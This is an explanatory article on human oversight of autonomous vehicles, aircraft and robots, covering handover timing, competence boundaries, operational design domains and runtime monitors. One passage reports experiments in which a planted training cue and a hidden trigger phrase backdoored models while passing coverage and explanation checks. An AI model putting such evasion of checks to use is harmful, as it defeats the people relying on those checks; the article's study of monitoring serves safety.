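# Human Oversight of Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems: Evidence for Operators, Timing of Handover and Limits of Model Competence

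## The operator's job and why it is difficult

In human oversight of a safety-critical autonomous system, people watch over, advise or take over from a machine that can injure someone when it goes wrong. Driverless taxis, aircraft autopilots, crewless ships, power grids and diagnostic software in hospitals all have some form of human oversight, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people assigned to the job monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, an agreed criterion or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. The person assigned to oversee the system is the *operator*, whether on board or in an office on another continent.

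Much of the difficulty now comes from *learned components*, the parts of a system whose behaviour engineers trained from data instead of writing as rules. To build software that recognises pedestrians, for example, engineers show it a very large number of labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The result is a *model*, which can be excellent on pictures that resemble its training data and poor on others.

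Anyone who assigns an operator to oversee a model has to answer three questions. What are the limits of the model's competence, and how can anyone tell when it is near them? When should a decision go to the operator? To decide well, what does the operator need to know about how the model is working?

The car industry has the most developed vocabulary for the limits of an autonomous system, set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by the engineering association SAE International. It uses *operational design domain* (ODD) for the conditions in which designers intend a system to work, such as roads, weather, time of day and speed. One of its examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. A *competence boundary* is the limit of the conditions and tasks in which somebody has shown that the model performs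 acceptably, and it can lie well inside the ODD. For example, the military vehicle's designers may have specified daylight but never tested the vehicle in low winter sun on wet tarmac.

### Five jobs under one name

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, starting with ordinary driving at Level 0. At Levels 1 and 2, the system steers, brakes or does both, and a human driver supervises it throughout. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving inside its ODD, but a qualified person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such person, because when it cannot continue, it brings the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition* itself. This is a stable state, usually a safe stop. Level 5 removes the limits of the ODD. The levels describe the role that a design assigns to the person, and SAE points out that a driver who neglects this role still has it, so a system's level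 is not evidence that anyone is watching.

Taking over from the system is the oldest of the operator's jobs, whether the operator is a driver or a pilot. A *handover* is the transfer of a decision, or of direct control, from the system to an operator, and responding to it is the Level 3 driver's whole job. This driver need not watch the road. SAE compares the alert to a fire alarm, which people notice without monitoring it. After the alert, the system keeps driving for "at least several seconds". *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review reporting that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take control. If that figure is even roughly right, several seconds is too short for a driver who has been reading. A pilot may have more time, but cannot stop mid-flight the way a driver can stop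 at the roadside.

In *remote assistance*, an operator at a distance gives the system information or advice, and the system keeps control of its own movement. For instance, a vehicle stops in front of an object that looks too large to drive over, and the assistant sees through its cameras that the object is an empty bag. Waymo writes in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its robotaxi staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle but answer requests from the driving system, which can use or reject their answers. The truck company Aurora has a similar arrangement. Interiano (2026) adds in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a truck that gets no answer should make a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway.

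In *remote driving*, a distant operator steers, brakes and accelerates in real time, which makes it much more sensitive to connection delay than remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on answers from seven companies, cites research in which a delay as short as 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. At 30 mph, a vehicle covers about four metres in that time. The companies' typical one-way delays ranged from roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. Nobody has established a comparable danger threshold for remote assistance. Of the seven, Tesla reported that its staff may remotely drive a vehicle in service at up to 10 mph.

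A control-room supervisor looks after a plant, a grid or several vessels, and has to notice trouble as well as respond to it. In autonomous shipping, the supervisor monitors the condition of the vessels and the traffic around them, and steps in as a backup. Saghafian and colleagues stress that supervisors need both enough knowledge to understand what the system is doing and the power to change it.

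Handover is different for a clinician who reviews referred cases, because the clinician takes over a decision instead of a moving vehicle. *Deferral* means that a model passes a case to a human instead of deciding it. Gaube and colleagues use the example of software that examines head scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist can usually take longer over a scan than a driver can over a junction, though a bleed is urgent too. The danger here is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information contradicts it. Highlights draw the radiologist's attention, so the radiologist may not look carefully enough at the rest of the scan.

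### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why these jobs are hard. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection and tend to be the hardest, and often nobody has given much thought to supporting the operator who has to do them. The machine now handles the easy cases that used to keep the operator in practice.

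She contrasts an experienced plant operator, who changes a setting with few actions and brings the output smoothly to its new level, with a novice, who overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. An experienced operator who has only monitored the plant for a long time loses some of this skill and, once the output starts to swing, cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or a misjudged control action. The operator also lacks an up-to-date understanding of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who take over when an automatic system fails have no such time to prepare, and they take over when something is already wrong and the work demands more skill than usual.

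Watching an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Attention to a display on which almost nothing happens fades within about half an hour. Bainbridge concludes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task", for a reason that would apply even to a person who never tired. The owner installed the computer because it decides faster than a human, using more variables and more exact criteria. A human therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was too weak for the task in the first place, it is unclear how the monitor could make that assessment.

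Bainbridge argues that how much a human can realistically help depends on how fast a failure develops. She recommends automatic shut-down where shutting down is simple and has minor consequences. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if none exists and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. People can take over unaided when the process allows them several minutes to think. The minimal risk condition of a Level 4 vehicle is equivalent to her automatic shut-down, although stopping on a level crossing is not simple and can have serious consequences.

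Bainbridge does not argue against automation, and some of the evidence she reviews supports it. In one set of experiments, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but in a cockpit simulator, where they were busier, they did better with an autopilot. She draws on small studies and plant experience, and does not estimate how much worse an out-of-practice operator performs. Her argument has still held up well. In a 2017 article also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch, writing after a career in accident investigation, judged the problems she described still unresolved. He cites an experiment in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller.

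Of the five jobs, the argument applies most strongly to that of the Level 3 driver, who may go months without a request. Remote assistants who answer requests all day get practice, and Bainbridge accepts that frequent alarms keep an operator experienced. But most of that practice probably comes from requests about empty bags and closed lanes, and it may not carry over to the rare request on which someone's safety depends.

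### What learned components add

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" because she worried about controllers that compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until it is too late to correct. But the machines she had in mind followed rules that people had written, and an engineer could look up the pressure range a valve controller was built for and set an alarm at each end.

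A learned component has no manual page that lists its limits. Those limits depend on what its training data happened to contain, and they often lie in combinations of conditions that no one thought to list, such as a reflective jacket in front of a wet road at dusk. An input unlike the training data is called an *out-of-distribution input*. The ODD gives only partial protection against such inputs, since it lists only the conditions that the designers thought of. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that to control a system, people must either define beforehand what it may do or judge its actions as they happen. Engineers can define this beforehand for a fuel injector pump, because they can formalise every relevant situation. Where they cannot, control depends on human judgement in real time, which Bainbridge found inadequate.

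Learned components also make errors with high confidence. Many recognition models end in a step called softmax, which turns a raw score *z* for each category into a share of the total:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The shares always add up to one, and the model can distribute them only among the categories it has. Suppose a model that recognises only pedestrians, cyclists and cars receives a picture of a loose horse. If the raw scores are 8 for cyclist, 2 for pedestrian and 1 for car, the formula gives "cyclist" a share of 99.7 percent. That number only compares cyclist with pedestrian and car, and does not measure whether the object is any of the three. An alarm that sounds only when confidence is low would therefore not sound.

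For this reason designers add a *runtime monitor*, a separate check that signals during operation when the model may be failing or outside its competence boundary. The monitor is also automated and has limits, so Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm system has broken down applies to it too.

The last difficulty is that a model's workings are hard to follow. Bainbridge held that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Models with millions of learned parameters do not meet that condition. An operator can instead have *process evidence*, which is information about how the model reached its output, such as which sensor it relied on or which part of the image weighed most. The usefulness of this evidence depends on its *faithfulness*, the degree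 to which it reflects what determined the output. A plausible explanation based on factors that played no part in the decision could mislead an operator more than having no explanation.

### An invented shuttle fleet

A worked example makes it easier to see how the three questions hang together. The fleet is invented, and so are all its numbers:

- 200 driverless shuttles are on the road, all at Level 4, and three remote operators are on duty.
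- A failure is an event in which the shuttle's own next action would be unsafe. One occurs per 100 vehicle-hours.
- A runtime monitor checks each shuttle every 10 seconds.
- An operator needs one minute to answer a request.

With 200 shuttles running, the fleet produces two failures an hour. A failure can occur without a crash, because a stop or an operator's answer may still prevent the unsafe action. The monitor checks each shuttle 360 times an hour, which makes 72,000 checks across the fleet, or 36,000 for every failure. Three operators who did nothing else could answer at most 180 requests an hour. They could not replace the monitor by watching the shuttles themselves, because each operator would have about 67 shuttles and 54 seconds an hour for each one.

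The staffing is thin, but not absurdly so. In February 2026 Waymo had approximately 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or one to about 43 vehicles, though not every vehicle is on the road at once. There is no real figure for the rate of requests, because all seven companies declined to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their assistants intervene.

Suppose a fire crew has laid a hose across a street, and a shuttle's model classifies the hose as a shadow with high confidence, so the shuttle plans to drive on. If the monitor detects nothing unusual, the three operators receive no request, so their skill and spare time make no difference.

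Suppose instead that the monitor does raise a warning. *Lead time* is the time between the warning and the moment at which intervention would be too late. Here it must be at least a minute, because an operator's answer takes that long. The first sign of trouble may also appear just after a check and go undetected until the next one, 10 seconds later. The sign must therefore appear about 70 seconds before intervention would be too late, even if an operator is free at once. Otherwise the shuttle has to stop and wait for its answer. A *predictive handover*, which starts when the system forecasts a failure, is meant to gain those seconds.

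An operator can give a wrong answer even when the request arrives in time. An operator who sees a small camera image, the label "shadow" and a button marked "proceed" has little reason to object. Process evidence might provide a reason, such as a laser sensor reading of a raised object where the camera model found a shadow. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey recounts a real case from a federal investigation, in which a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the vehicle incorrect information. The vehicle could have rejected the advice but did not. The senator's office leaves open whether the assistant was looking at an outdated picture or did not know the American rule.

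Evidence also affects the timing of the handover, because operators need time to read it. If fuller evidence made each answer in the invented fleet take two minutes instead of one, the operators could handle at most 90 requests an hour instead of 180. The monitor would also have to detect the hose a minute earlier, when the shuttle may still be several streets away.

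## Stating where a model is competent

An operator can take over at the limit of a model's competence only if somebody has worked out where that limit is. This work has four parts: listing the conditions in which the system will operate, listing what it has to do in them, deriving a narrower domain for each learned component, and attaching evidence and assumptions to every claim.

### From a list of conditions to a claim

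For road vehicles, the list of conditions has a standard format, ISO 34503, an international specification for ODDs from August 2023. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) cites it alongside an earlier British standard, PAS 1883. ODD lists typically cover road types and layout, speed, traffic, weather, light, connectivity, and special zones such as school areas and construction sites. For the invented shuttle fleet, the list might be city streets with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, at any hour, in dry weather, rain or light snow.

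These conditions do not define what the shuttle has to do in them. Required behaviours might include giving way to pedestrians, keeping out of closed lanes, obeying a police officer directing traffic, and stopping in front of a fire hose. Each behaviour needs a measurable pass mark, such as a distance or a time, because testers could interpret "handles closures safely" differently.

The operational design domain (ODD) of a whole vehicle is too coarse for any single model inside it. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore defines an ODD for each machine-learning part of a larger system, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains. According to *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), deriving these ODDs follows ordinary aerospace practice.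 Engineers already divide an aircraft's requirements among its subsystems and refine them at each lower level, considering safety, architecture and physical constraints. They can divide the operating conditions in the same way, so that each subsystem has its own set of conditions in which it must work properly.

The shuttle, for example, may be allowed to drive in rain at night, but its camera model may be good enough only on dry streets. The designers then have to compensate with a laser sensor, a lower speed or a stop. The camera model's domain also needs more detail than the vehicle's, because it has to include conditions such as glare and a dirty lens, which a vehicle's permit would not mention.

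The last part is to write each claim next to its evidence and assumptions. For the camera model, the claim might be that it detects objects at least 5 cm high from 30 metres away, on dry streets, in daylight or under working street lights. The evidence might be 3,000 staged passes without a miss. The assumptions would be that the lens is clean and that real obstacles resemble the boxes, branches and hoses in the trials. Writing the claim out this way makes a gap easy to see, because a fire hose in use usually lies on a wet street and the claim covers only dry ones.

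### Failures inside the listed conditions

A model can fail on combinations of conditions that nobody listed, so even a careful list does not define the limits of its competence. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* gives a reason to expect such gaps: engineers mostly use machine learning where they cannot fully specify the operating conditions, and let the model learn from examples instead.

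One alternative is to look for the boundary of a model's competence by making the model fail in simulation. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) did this in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* with TaxiNet, an experimental neural network that Boeing developed to help steer an aircraft along a runway. TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline, and a controller steers by that estimate. The team treated the network as a black box and assumed no knowledge of the gaps in its training images.

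The researchers described the environment through features that a person would recognise: the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm; the type of cloud; the amount of rain; and the aircraft's starting position and heading. A program generated combinations of these features, and a flight simulator turned each one into a run. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 metres of the centreline within 10 seconds and stay there. The researchers labelled each moment of 500 runs as safe if, after a gap of five time steps, the aircraft met the requirement in at least eight of the next ten. They then fitted a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the label from the features.

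The resulting monitor raised alerts mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, and the aircraft left the runway in most simulated runs under those conditions. The cause appeared to be the aircraft's own shadow. Alerts were much rarer on very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow. Someone reading a list of conditions would not have suspected "afternoon" or "clear weather". Some of the same researchers had earlier found this weakness by hand and removed it by retraining the network on images from clear afternoons.

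Even with the monitor, the aircraft left the runway in many runs, near the markers 1,000 feet along it. Long black skid marks covered the white centreline there, and the monitor's features did not include skid marks. The team added skid marks as a feature and had the new monitor check ten time steps together, because the aircraft recovers from a short patch of skid marks but can leave the runway on a long one. After ten steps over skid marks, the new monitor switched to a safe controller, a simple stand-in for a human pilot, which brought the aircraft back to the centre.

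This is good evidence that a search can find dangerous combinations no one would list, but weaker evidence that it finds all of them. The program combined hours and weather without help, but a person had to think of skid marks. Even after coarse rounding, the team counted 6,144 possible combinations of features. Most of them cannot be covered in 500 runs, so the decision tree has to generalise from the ones it has. The work was also done entirely in a simulator, and the paper shows example runs but gives no rate of missed failures.

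The bachelor's thesis *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) restates a definition from later work by Torfah's group that makes the skid-mark problem precise. The sequence of observations a system has made so far lies inside the domain if every run that could have produced it would still meet the requirement a fixed number of steps later. If the sensors cannot distinguish a run that would meet the requirement from one that would not, the sequence is therefore outside the domain. The hour and the weather alone cannot rule out skid marks ahead, so on a strict reading the original monitor should never have let TaxiNet steer on that runway.

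The same thesis suggests that learned boundaries get worse as scenes get busier. Cluitmans simulated three scenarios of increasing complexity in which a moving car had to avoid a parked one. Decision trees predicted collisions well in the simple scenarios, but in the more complex ones they raised far more alarms than there were collisions. A boundary like that would rule out much driving that the car could do safely.

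### The competence envelope

A more general approach is to describe the boundary by the amount of stress on the model, without naming every feature of the scene. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, use four kinds of stress: drift, when new inputs differ from the training data; scarcity, when there was little training data; contamination, when data are corrupt or hostile; and resource degradation, when the model has to run with less computing power, memory or sensor bandwidth. At any moment a system is at some point ω in the space of these four stresses. The *competence envelope* is the set of points at which the model's predictions and the explanations of them are both good enough:

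*C* = { ω : *R*(ω) ≥ *r*₀ and *F*(ω) ≥ *f*₀ }

Here *R* is the reliability of the predictions, *F* is the fidelity of the explanations, and *r*₀ and *f*₀ are thresholds that somebody has to choose.

In the experiments, the authors measure reliability by *coverage*, which is how often the model's set of possible answers contains the right one. The sets are large enough to do so 90 percent of the time under the original conditions, and the authors accept coverage of 88 percent or more later. To measure fidelity, they record how much weight the model gives each input feature and compare this pattern with a reference pattern. A distance of 0 means the two patterns match, and the authors accept distances up to 0.20.

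Most of the experiments use text, and none involves a vehicle. The main one uses 30,066 messages posted from January to June 2026 on eleven Telegram channels that report on war. A simple model, trained on January's messages, predicted which messages readers would forward most. Its coverage fell from 93 percent in January to 82 percent by May, and its share of confident wrong answers rose from 2 to 9 percent. Cutting the training data from 4,000 messages to 300 barely affected coverage, which was still 91 percent, but increased the distance in the weight pattern from 0.13 to 0.33. A check on predictions alone would therefore have passed a model whose weights had become unstable.

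Shakhovska and colleagues found the same pattern in 36,642 Reddit posts about climate, and across five types of model. In the three datasets where they tested scarce data and corrupted labels together, the effects on error added up, or nearly so, although they had expected combined stresses to do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Separate tests of those two stresses would therefore predict their joint effect fairly well, which makes it slightly easier to estimate the boundary of a model's competence.

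They include explanations in the definition because of a mathematical proof. The proof concerns two models that are identical except that one also gives weight to an input that is always zero in the test data. The two models give the same answers on every test, so no measure of accuracy, confidence or coverage can distinguish them. When the input is no longer zero in use, their answers differ. In a numerical example, one model was then right 82 percent of the time and the other 41 percent. For the shuttle, the input might be a kind of reflective tape that never appeared on the test streets.

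The proof shows that such pairs of models exist but not how common they are. Still, it applies to any test set, however large, so it gives a formal reason why good results under listed conditions cannot guarantee good results under other conditions.

The explanation check is less certain to catch the faulty model. In one experiment, a rare verbal cue was planted in the training messages so that the model treated it as a sign of popularity. An attacker who then added the cue to messages fooled the model 88 percent of the time, up from 28 percent. Meanwhile, coverage stayed at its target and measured accuracy rose from 73 to 89 percent. The distance measuring the shift in the weight pattern rose only from 0.10 to 0.18, still below the limit of 0.20, so the envelope as defined would have passed the compromised model.

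In a similar test on a small language model, a hidden trigger phrase worked at least 99 percent of the time, and neither coverage nor the weight pattern on clean text revealed it. The check also measures change from a reference, so a model that relied on a bad cue from the start would get a perfect score.

As one illustration, the study considers 17 war-damaged bridges near Kyiv. Satellite radar images from before and after shelling suggested damage to ten of them. The authors accepted eight of these findings and deferred the other two to human inspection because the earlier data on those bridges were unreliable. This is a sensible use of deferral, but it assesses only the quality of the data, not the model's explanations.

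They also used the envelope to score each input live, without needing the correct answers. When the model answered only the 70 percent of inputs with the best scores, its error rate fell from 29 to 23 percent on Telegram and from 32 to 27 percent on Reddit. This is an improvement, but an error rate of about a quarter is still far too high for controlling a vehicle.

For the shuttle fleet, the envelope would supplement the list of conditions. If a regulator wrote "drift below 0.5" in a permit, readers would not know which streets it covered. An engineer could still use the four stresses to find weak entries in the list, such as snow, for which the model had few training examples and the company has few hours of evidence.

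### How much a clean record supports

Suppose the shuttle company wants to claim that its vehicles almost never hit anyone. Its 200 shuttles, running day and night, log 300,000 vehicle-hours in about nine weeks. At one failure per 100 vehicle-hours, they fail about 3,000 times in that period, but suppose none of those failures ends with a shuttle hitting anyone.

If collisions with people happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

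e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

For 300,000 hours without a collision, the upper bound is one collision per 100,000 hours. The true rate could be much lower, but 300,000 hours are too few to establish that. A single collision in those hours would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or one per 63,000 hours.

This bound applies only to the mix of conditions in which the shuttles drove. Dividing the same clean record by condition gives much weaker claims:

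| Condition | Share of hours | Clean hours | 95% upper bound on collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All driving | 100% | 300,000 | 1 per 100,000 hours |
| Rain | 10% | 30,000 | 1 per 10,000 hours |
| Snow | 0.1% | 300 | 1 per 100 hours |
| Snow at roadworks | 0.001% | 3 | 1 per hour |

The three hours of snow at roadworks support no useful claim, and learned components tend to fail in combinations of conditions like this. The 300 hours of snow are probably weaker evidence than the table suggests. Two hundred shuttles collect 300 hours in 90 minutes, so all the hours could come from one snowy afternoon in one city. The formula treats those hours as independent, although they would share the same light and depth of snow, and much the same traffic.

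The table may be too pessimistic, because it treats the other 299,700 hours as if they contained no information about snow. Much of what a shuttle does in snow is the same as what it does in rain, so evidence can carry over. That is an assumption, and it belongs next to the claim, where a reviewer can question it. The company also needs to assume that the software has not changed, because strictly speaking an update restarts the count until new tests show how much of the old evidence still applies.

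Waiting for more snow is not practical. The fleet would need 300 million hours of ordinary driving, or about 170 years, to support a bound of one collision per 100,000 hours in snow. The company could instead send shuttles to a snowier place, stage the hard cases on a closed course, or simulate them and justify relying on the simulator. Until it has done one of these, it can take snow off the list. Staging cases can be much faster than waiting for them. In staged trials of the camera model, by the same rule, 3,000 passes without a miss support a bound of one miss per 1,000 passes, at least for objects like those in the trials.

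### California's freeway restriction

California regulators permit or forbid driverless driving largely by place. A map from the state's utilities commission (CPUC) shows Waymo's ODD in Northern California, including an expansion that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved on 21 November 2025. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from freeways. The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

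Waymo vehicles began driving into active freeway construction zones in the spring. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company paused freeway rides in May, filed a federal recall in June that described more than a dozen such entries, and later resumed service. On 5 November, three vehicles entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo vehicle on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, a manoeuvre in which they slow all the traffic behind them. An officer swerved in front of the vehicle to make it slow down.

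A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the driverless freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). He said the construction zones contained workers and equipment, and that vehicles kept entering them after earlier restrictions and corrections.

The freeway restriction fits these failures poorly. The vehicles had trouble with closures and police control of traffic, which also occur on city streets, where Waymo still carries passengers. The restriction therefore rules out a great deal of uneventful freeway driving and may leave the same weakness at lower speeds.

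Banning the vehicles from construction zones instead would have achieved little, because a vehicle can obey such a ban only if it recognises the zone, and that ability was in doubt. It can tell from a map that it is on a freeway. Torfah and colleagues made a similar choice when they based their monitor on the weather and the time of day and advised against relying on images from the camera whose network they were checking. A limit is enforceable only if the system can detect it without relying on the component that may have failed. Freeways also put road workers next to fast traffic, where a mistake is more likely to kill someone. The freeway restriction was therefore defensible as an emergency measure, though it is a poor description of what the vehicles cannot do.

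California already has a finer unit that might work, the temporary exclusion zone. Under the state's new rules for autonomous vehicles, local emergency officials may declare a zone that the vehicles must not enter and must leave if already inside, Sierra Daily News reports. If road agencies sent out planned closures in the same way, a permit could exclude them by location. This would not help with a closure that starts earlier than announced, or with a traffic break, which moves along the road and may begin without notice.

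Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway service. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company also restricted freeway operations in its other markets while it evaluated its performance, and said it would continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car. Potter adds that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and has cited 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers in earlier disputes.

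Even if that figure is right, it averages over all of Waymo's driverless miles with passengers, very few of which pass through a freeway closure. The shuttle fleet's 300,000 clean hours have the same weakness. The lack of injuries is only partly reassuring, because a handful of entries is a small sample. When three vehicles enter the same closure, a shared software error seems more likely than three isolated mistakes.

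The DMV's terms for lifting the restriction fit the failures better than the restriction does. Waymo has to show that its vehicles reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The amount of evidence needed depends on what "reliably" means. If it meant no more than one wrongful entry per 1,000 closures, Waymo would need to show about 3,000 encounters with closures and no wrongful entries.

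## Monitoring the competence boundary during operation

A safety claim describes the conditions in which a model has worked so far. Once the shuttle is on the road, a monitor has to check every few seconds whether it is still in those conditions. The monitor can't compare the model's answers with the right ones, because nobody has the right ones at that moment. If an onboard computer could identify the shape ahead as a hose with certainty, the shuttle would not need the camera model. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works, explain that runtime monitors therefore rely on proxies, such as a shift in the incoming data. The five main families of monitor miss different failures.

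### What monitors measure and miss

The simplest monitor directly checks whether the shuttle is inside its operational design domain. A map position shows whether it is on a permitted street, and a rain sensor, a clock and a speedometer cover many of the other listed conditions. These checks are easy to run, and an inspector can understand them. They miss every failure inside the listed conditions, such as TaxiNet's errors on clear afternoons, until somebody finds the pattern and adds it to the list. They also miss conditions that no sensor measures, such as a drop of water on the camera lens, which a rain sensor on the roof can't detect.

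An out-of-distribution detector measures how far an input lies from the training data. Two photographs of the same street differ in nearly every pixel, so many detectors instead compare *activations*, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes to produce its output. One simple score is the distance from the new input's activations to the nearest activations stored from training. In another method, random network distillation, engineers freeze a network with random settings and train a second network to copy its outputs on the training data. The second network tends to copy well on familiar inputs and poorly on unfamiliar ones, so its error serves as a novelty score. Neither method needs examples of failure, but both can react to harmless novelties, such as a bus shelter in a new colour, and miss an error in an ordinary-looking scene.

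Uncertainty monitors use signs of uncertainty in the model itself. The softmax share takes the least computation, but it can be high when the model is wrong, as with the loose horse classified as a "cyclist" at 99.7 percent. An *ensemble* is more informative. Engineers train, say, five versions of the model from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. If three versions output "shadow" and two output "object", an operator should probably take a look. However, five networks trained on the same pictures can share the same gap, and if those pictures include no horses, all five may output "cyclist". *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a model's own confidence has the same blind spots as the model, so it cannot serve as an independent check.

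A consistency monitor compares two sources that should agree, such as a camera and a laser sensor. *ActFovea* (2026) describes a monitor for robot arms that compares the motion in the camera images with the motion that the arm's joints and recent commands imply. When the researchers replayed a frozen image to the robot, the monitor triggered a safe failure procedure in every trial. A novelty detector could easily miss this fault, because each frozen image looks normal.

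A monitor can also compare successive plans. Many robot models plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. A detector called STAC measures how much the overlapping parts differ. It can catch a model that keeps changing its plan, but it would miss a shuttle that consistently plans to drive over the hose.

The last family consists of detectors trained on the model's activations to recognise signs of failure instead of novelty. Typically, engineers record the activations during successful and failed runs and train a small second network to tell the two kinds of run apart. The detector adds almost no computing time, because the model produces the activations anyway. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which a supplier may refuse. It also depends on the model it monitors. If the camera network treats the hose as a shadow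 at every stage of its processing, the activations may contain no sign of trouble.

### Novelty and error

Researchers have often judged monitors by how well they separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued that this is the wrong test. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's answer to an input *x*, and Ω(*x*) for the right answer. The model's scope is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

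*D* = { *x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) }

A perfect monitor would accept every input in this set and reject all others. The set, unlike novelty, depends on the model and not just the pictures, so two networks trained on the same pictures need different monitors.

A shuttle may stop for a carnival float even if its training data included none, because the float is large and in the way, yet miss an ordinary pedestrian at an ordinary crossing. To test how reliably novelty indicates error, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector, using the known origin of each image, and counted how many of the model's errors it caught across 54 combinations of image collections and networks. In the easiest case for the detector, the unfamiliar images showed categories that the model did not have, so every answer to them was wrong. Even then, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the errors in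 the median test, because the model had made those errors on familiar images.

The monitor did worse on familiar images that had been brightened, blurred, pixelated or altered to fool the model. It also rejected many correct answers on these images. One network was right on 94 percent of ordinary images and on 80 percent after a moderate increase in brightness, so a monitor that rejected all the brighter images would have rejected four correct answers for every wrong one.

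The 7 percent figure does not apply to a road vehicle. These tests mixed many unfamiliar images with the familiar ones, whereas a shuttle on its usual route rarely encounters anything new. Most of the shuttle's errors probably happen in familiar scenes, so a novelty detector would miss a much larger share of them.

Novelty scores cannot detect *concept drift*, which Naveed and colleagues describe as a change in the relationship between the inputs and the right answers, even if the inputs stay the same. For example, if a city opens its bus lanes to shuttles, the lanes look the same but the right behaviour changes.

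### Failure detectors for robot arms

Much of the recent evidence comes from robot arms doing tasks such as handling a towel, where they can fail hundreds of times without hurting anyone. Many of these arms run on *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers usually score a failure detector by its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

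*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a failure detector that learns only from successful runs. This is useful because nobody can collect examples of every failure in advance. In its best version, a network learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a standard bell-shaped distribution. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce unusually large noise values, so the detector uses the size of the noise as its alarm score. It raises the alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that varies over the course of the run.

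The team tested it on simulated tasks and on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the real robot. Those figures use whichever version of the score worked best in each case, so an engineer who had to choose one beforehand would do somewhat worse. STAC, which the team ran for comparison, needed 256 sampled plans at every step, which took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the team's own score. In nearly all the simulated cases, STAC raised its alarm only after a successful run would already have finished.

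The detector in *SAFE* (2025) learns from failures as well as successes. A small network reads the last layer of activations in the robot's model and produces a single failure score. It is trained on runs labelled only as successes or failures, without the time at which each failure began. It was designed to work on unseen tasks too, and across four simulated benchmarks it reached an average AUROC of 0.78 on them, compared with 0.74 for the best method based on distances between activations. Four measures of the model's confidence in its own output scored between 0.54 and 0.62, not much better than guessing. On a real arm with 13 tasks, however, no method scored above 0.64 on unseen tasks. The researchers suspect that real failures were too varied to leave a common trace in the activations.

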